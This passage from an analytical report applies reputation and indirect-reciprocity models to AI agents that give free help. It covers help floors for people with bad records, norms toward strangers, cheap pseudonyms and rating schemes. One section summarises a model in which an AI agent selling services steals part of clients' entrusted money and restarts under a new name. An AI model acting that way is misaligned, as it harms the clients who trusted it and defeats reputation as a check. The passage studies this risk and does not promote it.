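While the claim against Ann is unresolved, an AI agent doesn't have to refuse her help the way discriminators in the models refuse bad recipients. Discriminators have to refuse cheats because cheats would otherwise outcompete them, but an AI agent doesn't need to be repaid and can keep helping even if refusers earn more.

### Which reasons for refusing still apply

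An agent then has two practical reasons to refuse people with a bad record. Its resources are limited and some people will exploit them, and its generosity can change how people treat one another.

If the software company can spare ten free hours of an engineer's time a month and twenty people ask, an hour given to a cheat is an hour that somebody else doesn't get. This is a good reason to be careful with the engineer's time, but a poor reason to withhold a written answer that costs a fraction of a cent. Even the engineer's time can sometimes be protected without using reputations, since a limit of one hour per person stops anyone from taking all ten. Competition between companies is another limit on resources, because a company whose agent gave away too much could go out of business.

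The effect on people's incentives depends on how much of their help comes from such agents. Suppose that agents who help everybody make up a share a of all donors, and that the other donors discriminate. Someone who refuses a good recipient then risks losing help only from the others, so helping pays if

$$q(1-a)\,b > c .$$

With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.8, this holds as long as a is below 0.75. Agents could therefore supply almost three quarters of all help unconditionally before refusing to help became the better choice. One company's agent has almost no effect on whether that limit is reached.

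### How much help people with a bad record can keep

Suppose that all donors, human and artificial, give people with a bad reputation a share f of the help they give others. This share is the unconditional floor. A floor of 0.7 could mean 42 minutes of help instead of an hour, or the full hour in 70% of cases.

The following simplified calculation is original to this report. It assumes that nearly everyone is in good standing, that observers use the simple standing rule to judge every act correctly, and that the value of help is proportional to its amount. As in the derivation of q > c/b, it also assumes that donors treat unknown recipients as good and that a person makes one request on average before getting a chance to repair their reputation.

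The difference is that if Ann refuses a good recipient and the next donor knows about it, she now loses (1 − f)b instead of b. Helping therefore pays as long as

$$q(1-f)\,b > c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad f < 1 - \frac{c}{qb} .$$

With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.8, the floor can be anything below 0.75.

A floor greatly reduces the loss to someone with an undeserved bad reputation. If a false report counts against them for ten requests, they lose 10 × 0.8 × 5 = 40 on average without a floor, and 12 with a floor of 0.7. With the same floor, someone who did refuse to help and then repairs their reputation loses 1.2, slightly more than the 1 they saved by refusing.

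Generous strategies have similar limits. According to Schmid and colleagues, generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a partner's refusal, sustains cooperation if it forgives with probability 1 − c/(δb), where δ is the chance of meeting again. At that probability, helping and refusing are equally profitable, as they are under generous scoring. A floor below the limit keeps helping more profitable than refusing, and it doesn't change anyone's reputation.

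Considerate agents can produce such a floor through the weights they give to people's welfare. An agent with weight w helps if w times the recipient's benefit exceeds the agent's own loss, so if all requests are the same, it grants all of them or none. But suppose requests are equally valuable to the recipient, and the agent's loss varies evenly from zero to the full benefit. An agent with a weight of 1 then grants every request, and one with a weight of 0.7 grants the 70% with the smallest losses. The lower weight reduces the recipient's benefit by 30%, but it reduces the total gain, after subtracting the agent's losses, by only 9%, because the agent refuses the least worthwhile requests.

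The incentive comes entirely from the help that people with a bad record lose, so the agent can be as careful about harming them as it is with anyone else.

### Observers who disapprove of the floor

Under the simple standing rule, donors can give bad recipients a minimum level of help and keep a good reputation. But self-interested donors have no reason to give it, so a designer would have to build that minimum into the agent.

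Stern judging conflicts with a floor because a donor who helps a bad recipient gets a bad mark. Suppose the software company gives Shambaugh the full hour while he is in bad standing, and other donors have no floor. The company loses 1 by giving the hour and another 4 on average (q × b) from its own bad reputation. The first company to adopt a floor therefore loses the most from it.

If everyone adopts a floor of 0.7, a person loses only 1.2 by having a bad reputation, but more people have one. If donors give full help in 70% of cases, everyone knows all reputations, and 5% of intended help fails, about 87% of people are in good standing under stern judging, compared with 95% under simple standing.

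Observers could avoid the conflict by treating the floor as help that donors must give everybody, and judging only the help above it. A donor who gave a bad recipient 42 minutes would stay good, but one who gave the full hour would become bad. Observers would then have to agree on the size of the floor as well as on who is bad.

### Strangers with no record

Many people who write to an agent have neither a good record nor a bad one. Nakamura and Masuda searched for rules that work when donors and observers know only some recipients' reputations. They tested every combination of the 8 action rules and 64 assessment rules that are possible when a recipient can be seen as good, bad or unknown.

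The only action rule that sustained cooperation was to help recipients with a good or unknown reputation and refuse those with a bad one. An agent that refuses people because a search finds nothing about them is therefore following a rule that did not sustain cooperation.

The successful assessment rules differed in how they treated donors who refused to help strangers. What Nakamura and Masuda call suspicious norms give these donors a bad mark, while trustful norms give donors a good mark whether they help a stranger or refuse. Trustful norms lead to more help where they are stable, but suspicious norms can work when fewer reputations are known.

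Under a trustful norm, refusing a good recipient harms Ann's reputation only if the observer knows that the recipient was good. She then loses help only if the next donor knows about her bad mark. If these two events are independent and each has probability q, Ann gains by helping when q²b > c. At our values of b and c, q must exceed about 0.45, compared with 0.2 under a suspicious norm.

If the donor and the observer always know the same things about a recipient, only suspicious norms work. Under a trustful norm, a donor could then refuse every unknown recipient without getting a bad mark. Agents that use the same search engine come close to this situation. To keep self-interested agents helping strangers, observers would have to disapprove when an agent turns a stranger away.

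Under suspicious norms, a donor who refuses someone they know to be bad will get a bad mark from an observer who has never heard of that person. People who help everyone don't run this risk, and Nakamura and Masuda found that such people can displace discriminators if the benefit of help is large enough.

### When a new name is cheap

People can't change their names in Nakamura and Masuda's model, but on the internet they often can, so a stranger may be a cheat who has abandoned an old account.

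In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick studied what happens when people can freely take new names. In their model, people meet in random pairs and each decides whether to help the other. Each gets 1 if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 2. A share α of the players leaves after each round, and newcomers replace them.

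When players can't change their names, they can sustain nearly complete cooperation by refusing to help anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and then forgiving them. This fails if new names are free, because a player can refuse to help, take a new name and pass as a newcomer.

Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues". They help established players, who sometimes refuse to help them in return, so players lose out by starting over. In a large population the average payoff is then about 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. If one in ten leaves, the average is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better if players occasionally make mistakes or a few are malicious. Honest newcomers therefore have to accept worse treatment because they might be cheats who have started over.

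The same reasoning gives a limit for the donation game. Suppose a new name costs k, everyone can see that it is new, and newcomers get a share s of full help until they have helped somebody. Someone who refuses and then takes a new name saves c, pays k and loses (1 − s)b at the next request. This doesn't pay if

$$k + (1-s)\,b > c .$$

If newcomers count as good, then s = 1, and discarding a bad name is worthwhile unless a new one costs more than c. If names are free, newcomers can get any share of help below 1 − c/b, which is 0.8 at our values, without making it worthwhile to discard a bad name.

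The freedom to change names also limits how harshly donors can treat people with a bad record, because anyone who gets less help than a newcomer will start over under a new name. A floor reduces the temptation to do so. For example, a floor of 0.7 cuts the loss from a bad reputation from 4 per request to 1.2.

Feldman and Chuang reached a more pessimistic result in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*. They tested discriminators against people who never help and take a new name after every meeting. If half of the discriminators began with a good score, they could win only if they helped strangers less than half the time. Once the name-changers had gone, the average payoff was proportional to how often people helped strangers, so continued distrust kept it low.

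Their limit is stricter because their discriminators use image scoring, which gives a discriminator a bad mark for refusing a stranger. In the long run, discriminators get no more help than name-changers do. Excusing such refusals would solve this problem, but self-interested donors would then have no reason to help strangers. An agent with a fixed policy towards strangers doesn't need a self-interested reason to follow it.

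Friedman and Resnick point out that when names are charged for, a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep poor people out. But names that are easy to replace tend to protect cheats, who can start over in minutes with throwaway accounts. They don't help Shambaugh, who works under his own name and can't escape the attack on him by opening a new account.

### Agents that can abandon their own names

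AI agents can also abandon their names, and when they sell services, clients trust them with money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either work honestly for a fee or steal part of what clients have entrusted to it and start again with a worse record. A better and longer record attracts more business, so the agent has more to lose by cheating but also more to steal.

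They work out which effect is stronger when reputations change slowly. Let θ be the share of its business that the agent can steal, r the fee it earns on that business, and β the weight it gives to the next period. Without a deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

$$\theta > \frac{r}{1-\beta} .$$

The right side is what the agent would earn from each unit of business by collecting the fee forever. With θ = 0.7 and r = 0.06, it is 0.6 when β = 0.9, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. When β = 0.95, it rises to 1.2 and a better reputation has the opposite effect. If the temptation grows with reputation, a long record of honest work can be a poor guide to how an agent will handle a larger sum, although cheating may not pay yet.

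An agent can put down a deposit that it loses if it cheats. In simulations by Gatta and colleagues, this generally made cheating profitable in fewer situations. But deposits tie up money, and they show that honest agents then have less reason to put effort into their work. Cheating was also generally profitable in fewer situations if it forced the agent to start over completely than if part of its record survived. These results come from a model and don't show how often real agents cheat and disappear.

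A minimum level of help for everyone shouldn't include trusting them with money. Zhang and colleagues warn that a buyer who turns a reputation score directly into a payment decision may risk an unlimited amount. A company can answer an unknown agent's question in full and still refuse to pay that agent in advance.

Good records are also more useful if they are expensive to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by chains of past payments that connect them to a buyer's trusted network. It uses data from 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million in total, or about 9 cents each. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent. The paper estimates that its ratings are about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from a standard method based on similarities between buyers. But an honest newcomer would presumably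 have no such connections, so clients would still need a policy for strangers.

### Where, how long and on what evidence

A floor limits how much help a person can lose at each request because of a bad record. Designers can also limit where the record counts and how long it lasts, and set what evidence it requires.

Friedman and Resnick propose a way to keep records within one context without letting people escape them by changing names. Each person gets one permanent pseudonym per "arena", such as a group of related support forums. An intermediary checks the person's identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. A cheat can't get a second pseudonym in the same arena, and nobody can connect the pseudonym to the person's records elsewhere. The intermediary might still guess who owns a pseudonym that appears right after a request,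 so people should wait a random time before using theirs. The scheme wouldn't help people whose bad record is already attached to their real name.

Expiry matters because a false article can stay online whatever its target does. With a floor of 0.7, the target loses 2.4 if the article counts for two requests and 12 if it counts for ten. Deterring refusals doesn't require the longer period, because a refuser only has to lose more than they saved by refusing.

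A designer could choose a longer but milder penalty. If every bad mark lasts for L requests, the limit on the floor rises to 1 − c/(qbL), which is 0.975 for L = 10. But people who can't shorten the penalty have no reason to help anyone until it ends, unless another refusal would extend it.

Better evidence allows a higher floor. If observers give the wrong mark with probability μ, helping improves Ann's chance of a good mark by only 1 − 2μ, and the limit becomes

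$$f < 1 - \frac{c}{(1-2\mu)\,qb} .$$

At μ = 0.05 the limit is 0.72. At μ = 0.1 it is 0.69, so a floor of 0.7 would be slightly too high. When evidence is poor, more people need the protection of a floor, but the highest floor that preserves the incentive to help is lower.

Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but some guilty people will win them too. If half of the people who really refused to help could clear their names at once, the limit on the floor would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Unlike appeals, a floor and an expiry date protect people who never learn why an agent turned them down, so they matter more where agents act on web searches.

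### Whether a floor invites exploitation

Whether people will stop helping others and live off the floor depends on how high it is. The table uses b = 5, c = 1 and, except in the third column, q = 0.8. It assumes that people who follow the rule are always in good standing, that people who always refuse are always in bad standing, and that all help given under the floor comes from rule-followers.

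| Floor (f) | How much less a refuser earns per round if everyone else follows the rule | Lowest q at which helping pays | Share of people who must follow the rule for refusers to do worse | Loss from a false report that counts for ten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.20 | 6% | 40 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.27 | 17% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 38% | 20 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 79% | 12 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 | No share is enough | 10 |

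The objection has some force against a floor of 0.7. Helping is still the better choice, but only slightly, and refusing would become better if donors knew two thirds of reputations instead of four fifths. Refusing would also spread if more than about a fifth of the population did it. With a floor of 0.5, a falsely accused person loses 8 more, but the rule still works if donors know only half of all reputations, and far fewer people need to follow it. A designer who doesn't know q precisely should therefore set the floor well below the limit.

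These figures are for the case where everybody gives the floor. If only AI agents give it and they supply half of all help, a floor of 0.7 from them has the same effect on incentives as a floor of 0.35 from everybody. The agents can then be more generous than the table suggests, as long as the other donors keep refusing people with a bad record.

Granting a share of each request doesn't limit the total help a person gets, though. Someone with a bad record could ask for free help fifty times, or ask under twenty names and get a newcomer's share each time. To ration an engineer's time, the company would need both a minimum level of help and a limit per person, and the limit works only if the company can tell people apart. For answers that cost it almost nothing, it could help everyone.
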